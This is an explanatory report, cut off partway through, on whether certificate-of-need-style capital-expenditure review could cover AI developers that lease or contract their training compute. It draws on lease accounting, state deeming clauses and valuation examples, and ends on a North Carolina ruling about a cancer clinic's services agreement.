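# Whether Capital-Expenditure Review Can Reach Leased or Contracted AI Compute

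## How capital-expenditure review works and how AI developers obtain compute

Capital-expenditure review legally requires an organization to get a regulator's approval before it makes a capital expenditure above a set size. A capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, such as buildings and equipment, which a company records as an asset rather than a running cost. The best-documented laws of this kind are American certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital or clinic to get state approval before it builds, expands or acquires major equipment. A legislature could write a similar law for the computing clusters that train the largest AI models. But some leading developers rent nearly all their computing power ("compute") from other companies, and a firm that buys no chips and builds no data center might never make an expenditure that the law reviews.

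Whether capital-expenditure review covers rented compute depends on how the law defines an expenditure and on what the developer rents. Renting is not enough by itself to avoid review. North Carolina's certificate-of-need law, for example, counts leased equipment at its market value, as if the lessee had bought it. The argument that review does not apply is stronger when the developer buys computing time as a service, when another company pays for the cluster, or when the cluster is outside the state or country. Even then, the company that buys the hardware may itself need approval, so a cluster can be reviewed even if its main user is not.

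### The four steps of a review

The North Carolina General Assembly's current statute, *Certificate of Need*, requires anyone developing a new health service in the state to obtain a certificate first. It defines new health services to include "the obligation by any person of a capital expenditure" above a set amount. The word "obligation" means that the duty applies when the buyer commits to the spending. The statute defines a capital expenditure as a project cost that, under generally accepted accounting principles, a company may not charge as an expense of operation and maintenance. A further clause covers equipment that a person obtains by gift, lease or "comparable arrangement".

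A buyer must apply for a certificate when spending exceeds the review threshold. The statute's base thresholds are $4 million for a general project and $2 million for a single unit or system of medical equipment, and the state adjusts both each year for medical prices. The buyer must include the cost of studies, designs, consultants and staff time. Any acquisition of certain machines, such as linear accelerators and PET scanners, needs a certificate regardless of price.

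A review threshold can measure operating costs instead of capital. *Certificate of Need State Laws*, a list maintained by the National Conference of State Legislatures, showed three amounts for Alabama in 2024: $2 million for major medical equipment, $4 million for other capital expenditures, and $800,000 for new annual operating costs. A threshold on operating costs would seem to cover rent directly, regardless of how accountants classify it.

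The buyer then files an application, and the regulator judges it on need. In North Carolina, the health department uses a State Medical Facilities Plan, which it prepares with a coordinating council and the governor approves. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants these laws repealed, reports that regulators usually project need from population, the use of existing facilities and past experience. It adds that regulators in most states with these laws also hear objections from would-be competitors. An analysis cited in the paper found that regulators approved 77 percent of applications in Michigan, 57 percent in Georgia and 51 percent in Virginia. These figures exclude buyers whom the process deterred from applying.

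Finally, if a project goes ahead without approval, North Carolina's health department can deny or withdraw a certificate and impose penalties. It can also inspect construction contracts, purchase orders, debt instruments and loan agreements, which matters if a buyer argues that the deal was not a purchase. Even after approval, a change in a project's cost needs its own certificate if it exceeds 15 percent of the approved amount during development or in the year after completion.

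### Certificate of need since 1964

New York passed the first of these laws for health care in 1964. Slivinski and Mitchell count 26 more states that followed within a decade; Becker's ASC's *7 points on CON regulations over the years*, which draws on the Mercatus Center, gives 22. Federal support began in 1972. In 1974, Congress passed the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act and threatened to withhold federal funds from any state without a program. Lawmakers believed that providers were driving up health spending by acquiring expensive, unneeded equipment and buildings. Every state except Louisiana complied. Congress dropped the requirement in 1986, but many states kept their laws.

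*States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), by HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, counts 35 states and Washington, D.C., with certificate-of-need laws. Slivinski and Mitchell count 39 states because they include states that require a certificate only for ambulance services, such as Arizona and Minnesota. The number is likely to fall. Seventeen states have promised the federal government that they will loosen or repeal their laws to improve their chances of winning rural health grants. Tennessee will end the requirement for most acute care hospitals in 2030, and Maine has raised its capital-expenditure threshold from $3 million to $7.5 million.

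Certificate-of-need laws have a poor record of meeting their own goals, by their critics' count. Of 448 statistical tests that Slivinski and Mitchell tallied, 53 percent linked the laws to a bad outcome, such as higher spending or less access, and 12 percent to a good one. The tally gives weak and strong tests equal weight. It also bears on whether reviewing capital spending is good health policy, not on whether a buyer can avoid review by renting. The laws are useful for studying avoidance because legislators have had six decades to notice the ways around them and redraft.

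### Who stands behind a training run

A hospital that buys a scanner usually owns and uses it too. A frontier training run, which uses about as much computation as training the largest models of its time, tends to split the roles of buyer, owner and user among four parties.

- The developer designs the model and runs the training. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases of developers that own little hardware.
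- The compute provider sells access to chips. Most providers are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A provider may itself be a tenant: Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again.
- The data-center builder or landlord supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling, and may own none of the chips inside.
- The financier pays for the chips or the building, often through a special-purpose vehicle, a company created to own and finance one project.

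Anthropic deals with all three kinds of counterparty. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced its arrangements through other companies' filings and found that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, has a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf at a Kentucky campus, and leases Google's chips from a financing vehicle that bought them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google have overlapping roles, since they invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it.

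This division of labor makes the legal question hard. If a statute places the duty on whoever makes the capital expenditure, that duty could fall on the provider, the landlord or the financing vehicle, and on a large project each might bear it for a different part.

### How large the runs are, and who owns the hardware

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also reports that the compute used for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so if the trend has held, developers have probably trained larger models since without publishing the figures.

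Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates spread the price of the hardware over its working life and count only the run's share. An outlay law would instead count the full price of the cluster, which is much higher. Similarly, a tenant pays much less for a few months of use than the owner paid for the machines.

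Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column draws on Epoch AI's companion dataset, *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
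|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent, with co-owners at some sites |

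Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acquire "almost all" of their compute from cloud providers, though Epoch AI gives no exact percentage. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So the escape argument matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five developers in the table. For the other three, a parent company owns most of the hardware, and a corporate group that buys its own equipment is the familiar case for an outlay law.

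Anthropic's accounts show how little of a renter's compute appears as capital spending. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which precedes a public sale of shares, on October 26, 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which draws on that filing, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun at the end of June. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion over the same six months, more than eighteen times its spending on property and equipment. At least 66 percent of that $8.95 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

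A threshold of a few million dollars would still cover some of the $482 million. The sums a lawmaker would care about are in the contracts, and press totals for those vary widely. Forlini (2026) reported a total of up to $567 billion in Fortune's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Tom's Hardware put it at roughly $800 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the filing redacts one aggregate figure for committed spending and that outside estimates mix firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

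Forlini also reported that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, but the plan, called Anthropic Direct, is mostly another form of rental. Partners will supply the land and power and operate the site, and Anthropic will lease the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays Fortune's report.

### No known law reviews AI compute as a capital outlay

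As of December 2026, no known law anywhere requires a developer or compute provider to obtain approval for AI compute because of the size of the capital expenditure. Data centers do need permits. Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) reports that state and local authorities handle most siting, that federal approvals apply to particular items such as power plants, gas pipelines or the use of federal land, and that no single federal process covers every project. None of these approvals depends on whether anyone needs the computing capacity.

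The nearest known attempt was North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1579*, which Representative Anna Novak and colleagues introduced in early 2025. It would have required a data center to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, a type of permit that states traditionally require of utilities, before starting construction or operation. The state's Public Service Commission would have held hearings and could have granted the certificate, refused it, granted it for part of a project, or attached conditions. Applicants would have had to file a financial statement and a list of other data centers offering similar service in the area, which is close to the evidence of need in a hospital case.

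The bill's trigger, however, was electrical load rather than spending. It covered data centers that consume 20 megawatts or more, which is about one percent of OpenAI's total load at the end of 2025. It also covered only data centers "owned by an investor-owned utility" and exempted those operated by a cooperative. Read literally, the bill would not have covered a cluster owned by Microsoft or Amazon.

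The industry read the bill more broadly. Terry Effertz, who heads a state association of data centers, told the House committee that such certificates had been for public utilities, "not private businesses", and asked legislators to turn the bill into a study. Power companies and data-center operators largely opposed the bill, while some utility regulators supported it, according to MinotVoice's *Utilities push back on proposed regulations for big North Dakota power users*.

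The enacted text, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1579* (2025), gave Effertz the study and contains no certificate requirement. It orders the legislature's management committee to examine how large energy consumers affect the grid and whether the certificate process is "appropriate for private-sector end users". The House passed it 89 to 3 and the Senate 46 to 0, and the governor signed it on April 28, 2025, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *HB 1579* (2025). The findings go to the next legislative assembly, in 2027. A companion measure, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *North Dakota House Bill HB1427* (2025), proposed to give the same commission power over where data centers may be built.

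### The escape argument in five premises

With no AI statute to test, the argument that rented compute escapes has to be tested against the laws that do exist. It rests on five premises:

1. Rent is not a capital expenditure.
2. Bought capacity is not an acquisition.
3. The owner's outlay is not the developer's.
4. Each contract is below the threshold.
5. The cluster is outside the jurisdiction.

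A developer does not need all five for every deal. What it needs depends on the contract.

| Kind of deal | Premises the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Lease of identified chips or of a building | Rent is not a capital expenditure (1) |
| Service contract for computing time, without control of identified equipment | Rent is not a capital expenditure (1), and bought capacity is not an acquisition (2) |
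| Cluster that a provider, landlord or special-purpose vehicle builds or buys for one customer | The owner's outlay is not the developer's (3), plus whatever the lease or service contract itself requires |
| Capacity that the developer takes in several separate contracts | Each contract is below the threshold (4), if leases or services do count as outlays |
| Cluster in another state or country | The cluster is outside the jurisdiction (5), which is enough alone |

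The argument that a service contract falls outside review needs two premises because a statute can have two separate triggers. In North Carolina, one provision covers capital expenditures above $4 million, and another covers the acquisition of major medical equipment by purchase, lease or comparable arrangement. A buyer who shows that its payments are operating costs has addressed only the first provision.

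The premises also differ in who escapes review. If rent is not a capital expenditure, buying capacity is not an acquisition, and the owner's spending is not attributed to the developer, the developer has nothing to file. But the owner has still spent the money, and a law that applies to "any person" can require the owner to apply. A regulator could then refuse to approve the cluster without the developer taking part. If the cluster is abroad, neither company files.

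Small contracts could in principle exempt both parties from review, if the owner also splits its equipment purchases into small ones. That looks difficult at current prices. Payments under Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, exceed North Carolina's $4 million review threshold in less than three hours.

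## How the law treats leases as capital expenditures

Several certificate-of-need laws count leases as capital expenditures. This contradicts the first premise of the escape argument, which is that rent is not a capital expenditure. Accountants treat some rent as an operating cost, so a statute that relied only on accounting rules would not cover that rent. North Carolina, Maine, Rhode Island and West Virginia cover it with a deeming clause, which counts a lease as a capital expenditure as if the tenant had bought the equipment. A tenant in those states can still dispute whether its contract is a lease and how much the leased equipment is worth.

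### What accountants capitalize

A company that buys a server capitalizes it, spreading the cost over the server's expected useful life. It records electricity, repairs and wages immediately as operating expenses. Nearly all of a data-center owner's other spending is capital expenditure. *Building the AI Backbone* (2026), an accounting guide from the consultancy Uniqus, cites a McKinsey breakdown in which servers, chips and networking take about 60 percent of data-center investment, power and cooling about 25 percent, and land and buildings about 15 percent. Owners capitalize the hardware under ASC 360, the American accounting standard for property and equipment.

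Two other standards, ASC 842 and IFRS 16, govern a tenant's accounts. ASC 842 is part of the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) that American companies follow, and IFRS 16 applies to companies in many other countries. Under both, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet as an asset (the right to use the equipment) and a liability (the rent it still owes). Both let a tenant leave out leases of twelve months or less.

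ASC 842 also separates finance leases from operating leases. A finance lease is close to a purchase, for example because it lasts for most of the equipment's remaining life or because the present value of the rent is nearly the whole price. Any other lease is an operating lease. The lessee records an asset in both cases, but it reports the cost of an operating lease as ordinary rent expense. IFRS 16 doesn't make this distinction for lessees.

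Certificate-of-need statutes commonly start from the same GAAP test as North Carolina's, which excludes operating expenses. A purchase meets that test and a finance lease probably does too, but a short lease that the tenant leaves off its balance sheet does not. An operating lease longer than a year is arguable, because the tenant records an asset but charges the rent as an operating expense. Legislators wrote the test decades before ASC 842, and it does not settle which fact controls.

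### How accountants tell a lease from a service

None of this matters unless the contract contains a lease. ASC 842 and IFRS 16 use nearly the same tests, and an accountant works through three of them:

1. **Identified asset.** The contract specifies the equipment, or the supplier in effect specifies it by handing over particular machines.
2. **Substitution.** The supplier has no substantive right to swap the equipment. A right is substantive only if the supplier can in practice make the swap throughout the contract and expects to gain more from it than it costs.
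3. **Control.** The customer gets substantially all the economic benefits of using the equipment and has the right to direct that use.

*Definition of a Lease* (2023), a staff paper from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which issues IFRS 16, shows how hard it is for a supplier's right to swap equipment to keep a contract from being a lease. The case is a ten-year contract for 100 electric-bus batteries. The supplier can swap any battery at any time but must compensate the customer for lost revenue, and it expects no gain from replacing a battery less than three years old. The committee that interprets the standards decided that the supplier's right was not substantive, because the supplier could not expect to benefit from it throughout the contract, so each battery was an identified asset. A right to swap equipment only for repairs or technical upgrades is not substantive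 either. A customer that cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right is substantive must presume that it is not. EY (2023) advised companies whose contracts contain substitution rights to check their accounting against the decision.

Ordinary cloud contracts usually fail these tests, so they count as services. A customer that rents a few hundred chips by the hour does not choose which machines run its job. The provider can move the work among thousands of similar machines in its own buildings at little cost, and it gains by doing so because it can fill idle machines and take others out for maintenance. The IASB notes that substitution is more likely to cost more than it brings in when the equipment is away from the supplier's premises, which is seldom the case for a cloud provider.

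A dedicated cluster, which a provider reserves for one customer for the length of a contract, looks more like the batteries. The machines count as identified once the provider hands them over, even if the contract lists no serial numbers. Moving a customer off tens of thousands of connected chips would interrupt its training run, and a provider that had to pay for the delay would rarely profit from the move. The customer also has exclusive use of the machines, so it gets substantially all the benefits.

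The remaining test is whether the customer has the right to direct the asset's use. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset*, part of the accounting firm's guide to ASC 842, illustrates this with a power plant. A utility agrees to buy all the electricity from a gas-fired plant for five years. It pays $300,000 a month to reserve the plant plus $25 for each unit of electricity, and it accepts whatever the plant produces. The utility takes all the output, but the contract may not be a lease, because the utility may not control how the plant runs. Dispatch rights, which let a customer decide whether, when and how much a plant generates, would point toward a lease.

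A developer that decides which models to train on a cluster, and when, has something close to dispatch rights, while one that submits jobs to a queue run by the provider has much less control. According to Deloitte, a customer that was significantly involved in designing the equipment may also have power over it, even if the supplier operates it. That could apply to a developer that specifies a cluster's layout before the provider builds it.

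In the battery case, the committee assessed each battery separately because each worked in its own bus and did not depend on the others. Chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, so an accountant might reasonably treat a server or the whole cluster, rather than each chip, as the asset.

A contract's name does not determine whether it is a lease. Simon Connor, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), describes a financing model built on "GPU-as-a-Service lease cash flows", a phrase that uses both "service" and "lease" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). Companies also classify similar arrangements differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) reports that the payments company PayPal included data centers among its leases, while Block, another payments company, recorded the costs of similar third-party facilities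 as product development expenses. The AI developer Anthropic has already classified a great deal as leases in its registration statement.

What a statute covers under these tests also changes when the accounting standards change. Under ASC 840, which ASC 842 replaced, a contract could count as a lease simply because the customer took nearly all of an asset's output under a certain kind of pricing. ASC 842 removed that rule, and Deloitte names power-purchase and manufacturing supply contracts as the ones most affected. A review law tied to GAAP could have stopped covering some of those contracts without any vote in the legislature.

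### Deeming clauses

A deeming clause treats a lease as if the tenant had bought the equipment. If the purchase would have needed approval, so does the lease, regardless of how the rent is accounted for.

Section 1122 of the Social Security Act, which created a federal review program in 1972, contains both an accounting definition of capital expenditures and a separate rule for leases. States that signed an agreement with the federal government reviewed hospitals' proposed capital expenditures. The law did not forbid any spending, but if a hospital gave no notice or went ahead against the state agency's finding, the government could leave the related depreciation, interest and return on equity out of its Medicare and Medicaid payments.

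Subsection (g) of the Social Security Administration's *LIMITATION ON FEDERAL PARTICIPATION FOR CAPITAL EXPENDITURES* defines a capital expenditure as one that GAAP does not treat as an operating expense and that exceeds $600,000 (or a lower state figure), changes the number of beds, or substantially changes the hospital's services. It does not mention leases. A hospital that rented a $1 million scanner and properly charged the rent as an operating cost would have made no capital expenditure under this definition.

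Subsection (e) separately covers a hospital that leases a scanner instead of buying it. If the government would have excluded an amount after a purchase, it deducts a "reasonable equivalent" of that amount from the hospital's allowable rent. It also deducts any lease deposit when it calculates the hospital's return on equity. The existence of subsection (e) suggests that Congress did not expect the accounting definition to reach leases. Pennsylvania's regulation under Section 1122, in the Pennsylvania Code, covers both leased and donated equipment.

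The state laws go further than Section 1122 because they prohibit the transaction instead of reducing a payment. North Carolina's clauses are in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Definitions* and *Activities requiring certificate of need*, and West Virginia's clause is in the West Virginia Legislature's *Definitions*. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces Maine's definitions, and Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces Rhode Island's.

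| Law | How it covers a lease | Value it gives the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1122(e) | Reduces allowable rent if a purchase would have led to an exclusion | "Reasonable equivalent" of the amount excluded after a purchase |
| North Carolina | Requires a certificate for a lease or comparable arrangement if a purchase would have needed one | Fair market value or cost, whichever is greater |
| Maine | Includes leased property and equipment in the definition of a capital expenditure | Fair market value |
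| Rhode Island | Deems the lease a capital expenditure if a purchase would have required review | None stated |
| West Virginia | Counts an expenditure made to obtain a facility or equipment by lease or comparable arrangement | None stated for an ordinary lease |

The differences in the last column matter most. Maine and North Carolina count the value of the equipment instead of the rent, so a tenant can't lower the counted expenditure by negotiating a low rent or a short term. Rhode Island's clause implies that the purchase price counts but doesn't specify whether that is the price of new or used equipment.

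West Virginia's wording is weaker. Its definition covers an expenditure that is for a lease and exceeds the "expenditure minimum", and the most natural reading is that the rent itself must exceed the minimum. Fair market value matters only when someone transfers equipment for less than it is worth. The minimum is now $100 million, although the West Virginia Health Care Authority's *CON Glossary of Terms* still shows $5 million. A hospital that leased a $150 million building for five years at $15 million a year would pay $75 million in rent and could argue that it did not have to file an application. A regulator could reply that the statute defines the minimum as a "cost of acquisition", which sounds more like the price of the equipment.

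In North Carolina, a tenant needs the certificate before it signs the lease. The General Assembly's rule treats any enforceable contract to build, acquire, lease or finance a capital asset as a commitment to spend, unless the contract expressly depends on getting a certificate. Under such a rule, a developer could not sign a long lease now and apply for a certificate when the machines arrived. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun would already count as commitments.

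Some laws reach rented equipment without a deeming clause. Rhode Island, like Alabama, has a threshold for operating costs. It reviews a health service that a facility did not offer in the previous year if the service adds more than $1.5 million to operating expenses, a base figure that rises with inflation. Another method is to list the machines that require review, as North Carolina does. In 1987 Washington had a deeming clause much like Rhode Island's. The Washington State Legislature's *SUBSTITUTE SENATE BILL NO. 5886* (1987) proposed to delete that clause, along with the general review of capital spending, and instead require review when any provider acquired PET scanners, MRI scanners or other major equipment on a list.

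Some certificate-of-need laws expressly exempt computers. Maine exempts information and communications systems from its review of capital expenditures, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the provision. In 1987, Washington largely exempted data-processing equipment that a hospital did not use directly in care. A legislator who borrowed the deeming clause for AI would have to omit those exemptions.

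### Four ways to value a lease

A law that counts leases still needs a number to compare with its threshold. It could use:

- the rent that the tenant has paid, in total so far or in a given year;
- the total rent over the term of the contract;
- the fair market value of the equipment, which is what it would fetch in an open sale;
- the equipment's cost or its fair market value, whichever is greater, as in North Carolina.

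A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. A developer rents a dedicated cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips under a law with a $1 billion review threshold. The prices are rough because they come from Compute Law Blog, an unsigned source. A server with eight H100s costs $320,000, or $40,000 a chip, so the cluster is worth $4 billion. On-demand rent ranges from $1.49 to $3.90 per chip-hour, and the example uses $2.50.

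100 days: 100,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2.50 = $600 million

Four years: 100,000 chips × 35,040 hours × $2.50 = $8.76 billion

| Measure | 100-day rental | Four-year rental |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting rules alone | Nothing, if the tenant leaves a short lease off its balance sheet | Present value of the rent, somewhat under $8.76 billion: above the threshold |
| Rent paid in the first year | $600 million: below | $2.19 billion: above |
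| Total rent over the term | $600 million: below | $8.76 billion: above |
| Fair market value | $4 billion: above | $4 billion: above |

The four-year lease exceeds $1 billion on every measure. It would probably be a finance lease, since four years is most of an AI chip's useful life on common assumptions, so even a law without a deeming clause would cover it. The blog reports discounts of 40 to 75 percent for customers who reserve chips for one to three years, but even at 75 percent off, the four-year rent would still be about $2.2 billion.

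The 100-day rental is the contested case. Even at $3.90 an hour, its rent is $936 million, below the $1 billion threshold. Only the equipment's value exceeds the threshold, so the rental would be covered only under a clause like Maine's or North Carolina's.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its rated peak for training. If the cluster's chips averaged 40 percent of that peak, the cluster would perform about 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 70 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer could therefore rent enough compute for a training run close in size to the largest known one and stay well below a threshold based on rent.

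Each measure has problems. Rent already paid is a poor basis for advance approval because, at $6 million a day, the developer in the example would not reach $1 billion until day 167, when the run might already be over.

Total rent is known at signing if the term is fixed. Measuring a lease this way resembles the method in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have priced a training run at cloud rates. But a tenant could keep that total low by signing for 100 days with an option to renew. Accountants include renewals that the tenant is reasonably certain to take up, and a statute could do the same or rely on aggregation rules. Total rent also includes electricity, staff and the provider's profit, which helps explain why four years of rent can be more than twice the price of the chips.

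Fair market value does not depend on the lease's term, but someone has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on what counts as the equipment. Compute Law Blog puts networking, storage and related infrastructure at another $80,000 a server, and full deployment, including space, power and cooling, at $500,000 a server. The same cluster is worth $4 billion counting only the servers, $5 billion with the related infrastructure, or $6.25 billion fully deployed. North Carolina counts installation and other activities essential to making major medical equipment operational, so its approach would support one of the higher figures.

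North Carolina also has a safe harbor for estimates. If a licensed architect or engineer certifies that a project will cost no more than the threshold, the North Carolina General Assembly's rules treat the project as below the threshold even if it ends up costing more. The estimate must include the fair market value of leased equipment and must be in place at least 60 days before the facility commits to the expenditure. The facility must report an overrun within 30 days of the expenditure. Under a similar safe harbor for AI clusters, whether a project was reviewed would depend heavily on the appraiser's valuation of the chips.

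Under North Carolina's "whichever is greater" rule, a cluster that cost more than the threshold stays reviewable no matter how far its market price falls. If the provider paid $40,000 a chip and the same chips now sell for $9,000, the cluster's fair market value would be $900 million, below the threshold, but its cost would still be $4 billion. When chips are scarce and used ones sell for more than the owner paid, the market value counts instead. The statute does not specify whose cost counts in a lease, though the most likely reading is the owner's purchase price.

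### A quarter of a cluster

Many customers rent part of a cluster. If the developer in the example rented 25,000 of the 100,000 chips under a contract that assigned it particular servers, the simplest method would be to value those servers. At $40,000 a chip, they are worth exactly $1 billion, and adding a share of the networking would put the total above the threshold.

A regulator might argue that a lease of part of a cluster should be valued as if it covered the whole cluster. North Carolina defines major medical equipment as a single unit or a "single system of components with related functions", and the regulator could say that the chips in a training cluster form a single system because they share a network. But if four developers each leased a quarter of a $4 billion cluster, they would then count as acquiring $16 billion of equipment in total. Valuing only the chips that each tenant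 uses avoids this overcounting, but it also lets a developer rent 20,000 chips in each of several clusters and keep each contract below the threshold, unless an aggregation rule adds the contracts together.

A contract for a quarter of the cluster's capacity is harder for review to reach when it assigns no particular machines. Accountants would treat it as a service, because the customer has no identified equipment and gets far less than substantially all the benefits of the cluster. A deeming clause would apply only if the contract were a "comparable arrangement", a phrase that North Carolina's Court of Appeals had to interpret in a case about the Hope cancer center.

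### Hardware that the provider already owns

A developer may also rent machines that have been running for years. North Carolina's clause has no exception for used equipment, so leasing it requires a certificate if buying it would have. The state reviews some health facilities twice, because a person who buys or leases one needs a certificate if the earlier owner developed it under a certificate.

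Whether to review a lease of already approved machines depends on the purpose of the law. Certificate-of-need laws try to prevent unneeded capacity, and leasing existing machines adds none. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly notes that leasing chips lowers the initial cost of access but does not directly increase the supply of new chips. If the provider has already obtained approval for the cluster, reviewing each tenant would repeat the same inquiry into need.

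A law aimed at frontier training would have a stronger reason to review the lease. The provider's application might have described a general-purpose cloud, and the lease could be the first sign that one developer will use the whole cluster for a single model. If the provider bought the hardware before the law took effect, the lease would also be the only chance for review.

### Brief rentals at full value

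Full-value deeming would burden short rentals as heavily as purchases. In the example, renting the cluster for one hour costs $250,000, but the law would treat the rental as a $4 billion acquisition because the deemed value does not depend on the lease's length. A customer with a short, urgent job would have to file the same application as a company buying the cluster outright, and the job could be worthless by the time the regulator decided.

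The health-care rule counts leased equipment at its full value. Hospitals usually lease a scanner for years, so leasing one differs little from buying it. Computing time can be rented by the hour, which is a serious objection to applying the rule to it unchanged. The best defense of counting full value is that a large training run takes only months, and the tenant keeps the trained model after returning the chips.

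A legislature could exempt rentals below a minimum term. Two West Virginia tax-credit statutes, *West Virginia Code §11-13Q-8* and *West Virginia Code §11-13C-6*, show how such a rule might work. They count leased equipment as investment according to the length of the lease. One third of the rent counts if the lease runs at least four years, and two thirds counts if it runs at least six. Under §11-13Q-8, all of the rent counts if the lease runs eight years or more, except rent due after the end of the equipment's book life.

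On that scale, the four-year lease in the example would count for $2.92 billion. A three-year lease would cost $6.57 billion but count for nothing. The steps do little harm in a tax credit, because taxpayers want their leases to count and so have a reason to sign longer ones. Under a review law, developers would want their leases not to count, so they would sign for just under four years.

A pro rata rule avoids the steps by multiplying the value of the equipment by the share of its useful life that the tenant rents. If a chip lasts five years, the 100-day rental counts for about $219 million and the four-year rental for $3.2 billion. A tenant of the whole cluster would reach $1 billion after 15 months. The rule is fairer to short-term customers, but it exempts the 100-day training run by an even wider margin than total rent does.

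Medicare tests the substance of sale-and-leaseback deals, in which an owner sells property and rents it back. Under the regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a hospital must show that the rent is reasonable, that no adequate alternative was cheaper, and that it leased for economic and technical reasons. Otherwise, it can include no more in its capital-related costs than it could have if it still owned the property. A review law could similarly count leases at full value only when they work like purchases. Long leases of custom clusters would probably qualify, but a genuine 100-day rental would not.

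Faster review could also reduce delay without lowering the value. North Carolina already has an expedited process for noncompetitive projects under $5 million if nobody requests a hearing and the department sees no need for one. The state also lets parties sign a contract that depends on the certificate, so a tenant could reserve capacity while it waits. A similar track for short rentals would need its own limits, since $5 million would rent the example's cluster for only 20 hours.

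A minimum term seems the most practical of these changes for hourly customers, if it is short. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to match the estimated computation for Grok 4, so the twelve-month cutoff common in accounting would exempt the whole run, while a 30-day cutoff would not. But a million H100s could finish the same run in about two weeks, so even a 30-day cutoff would eventually exempt runs of that size unless the legislature shortened it as clusters grew.

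## When contracted capacity counts as an acquisition

A developer can accept that leases count as capital expenditures and still argue that it leases nothing, because it buys computing time as a service and the provider keeps the machines. This is the second premise of the escape argument, that bought capacity is not an acquisition. A North Carolina cancer clinic made the same argument about scanners and radiation equipment, and lost before the state's regulator in 2008 and in the courts afterward. The regulator decided that the clinic would acquire the equipment by "comparable arrangement", because the contract would let it use the machines to offer services without owning or leasing them.

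An AI law with the same wording would probably cover a dedicated cluster. Capacity in a shared cluster is harder to call an acquisition, and hourly rental is harder still.

### The clinic's request

Hope, A Women's Cancer Center, offered chemotherapy in Asheville, in Buncombe County, and had a 2005 certificate for mammography, x-ray and similar equipment. It wanted to add a linear accelerator (which treats tumors with radiation), an MRI scanner, and a combined PET and CT scanner that would also help plan radiation treatment. Instead of buying or leasing them, Hope planned to sign a "Services Agreement" with an out-of-state company it did not name.

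In *Declaratory Ruling*, Robert Fitzgerald set out the terms as Hope's lawyers described them. The provider would buy the machines outside North Carolina, keep title and bear the risk of loss. It would insure the machines, pay the taxes on them, and provide some staff, maintenance and supplies. The contract would not name particular machines, so the provider could choose any that met the specifications and substitute others when necessary. The machines would operate only in an extension of Hope's building and be removed when the agreement ended.

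Hope asked the state to rule that it needed no certificate, and two affidavits supported the request. In one, an accountant swore that Hope's fees would be operating expenses under generally accepted accounting principles. In the other, an architect certified that Hope's own capital costs would be $1,946,052, a figure that left out the machines and fell just below the $2 million review threshold at the time.

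Contracts of this kind exist in health care. *Exhibit 10.63*, an agreement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, requires a medical center to make "Purchased Services Payments" for equipment at its site for ten years, starting when the center performs its first procedure on the equipment. The payments are nominally for services, but the center gets long-term use of a machine.

### The ruling of January 2008

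Fitzgerald, who directed the state's Division of Health Service Regulation, denied the request. He first considered who had to comply. The law applies to any "person" who offers or develops a new health service, and offering a service includes holding oneself out as able to provide it. Hope was a "person" under the law, and the provider almost certainly was too. One or both would be offering the service, so Fitzgerald did not need to decide which was the real operator.

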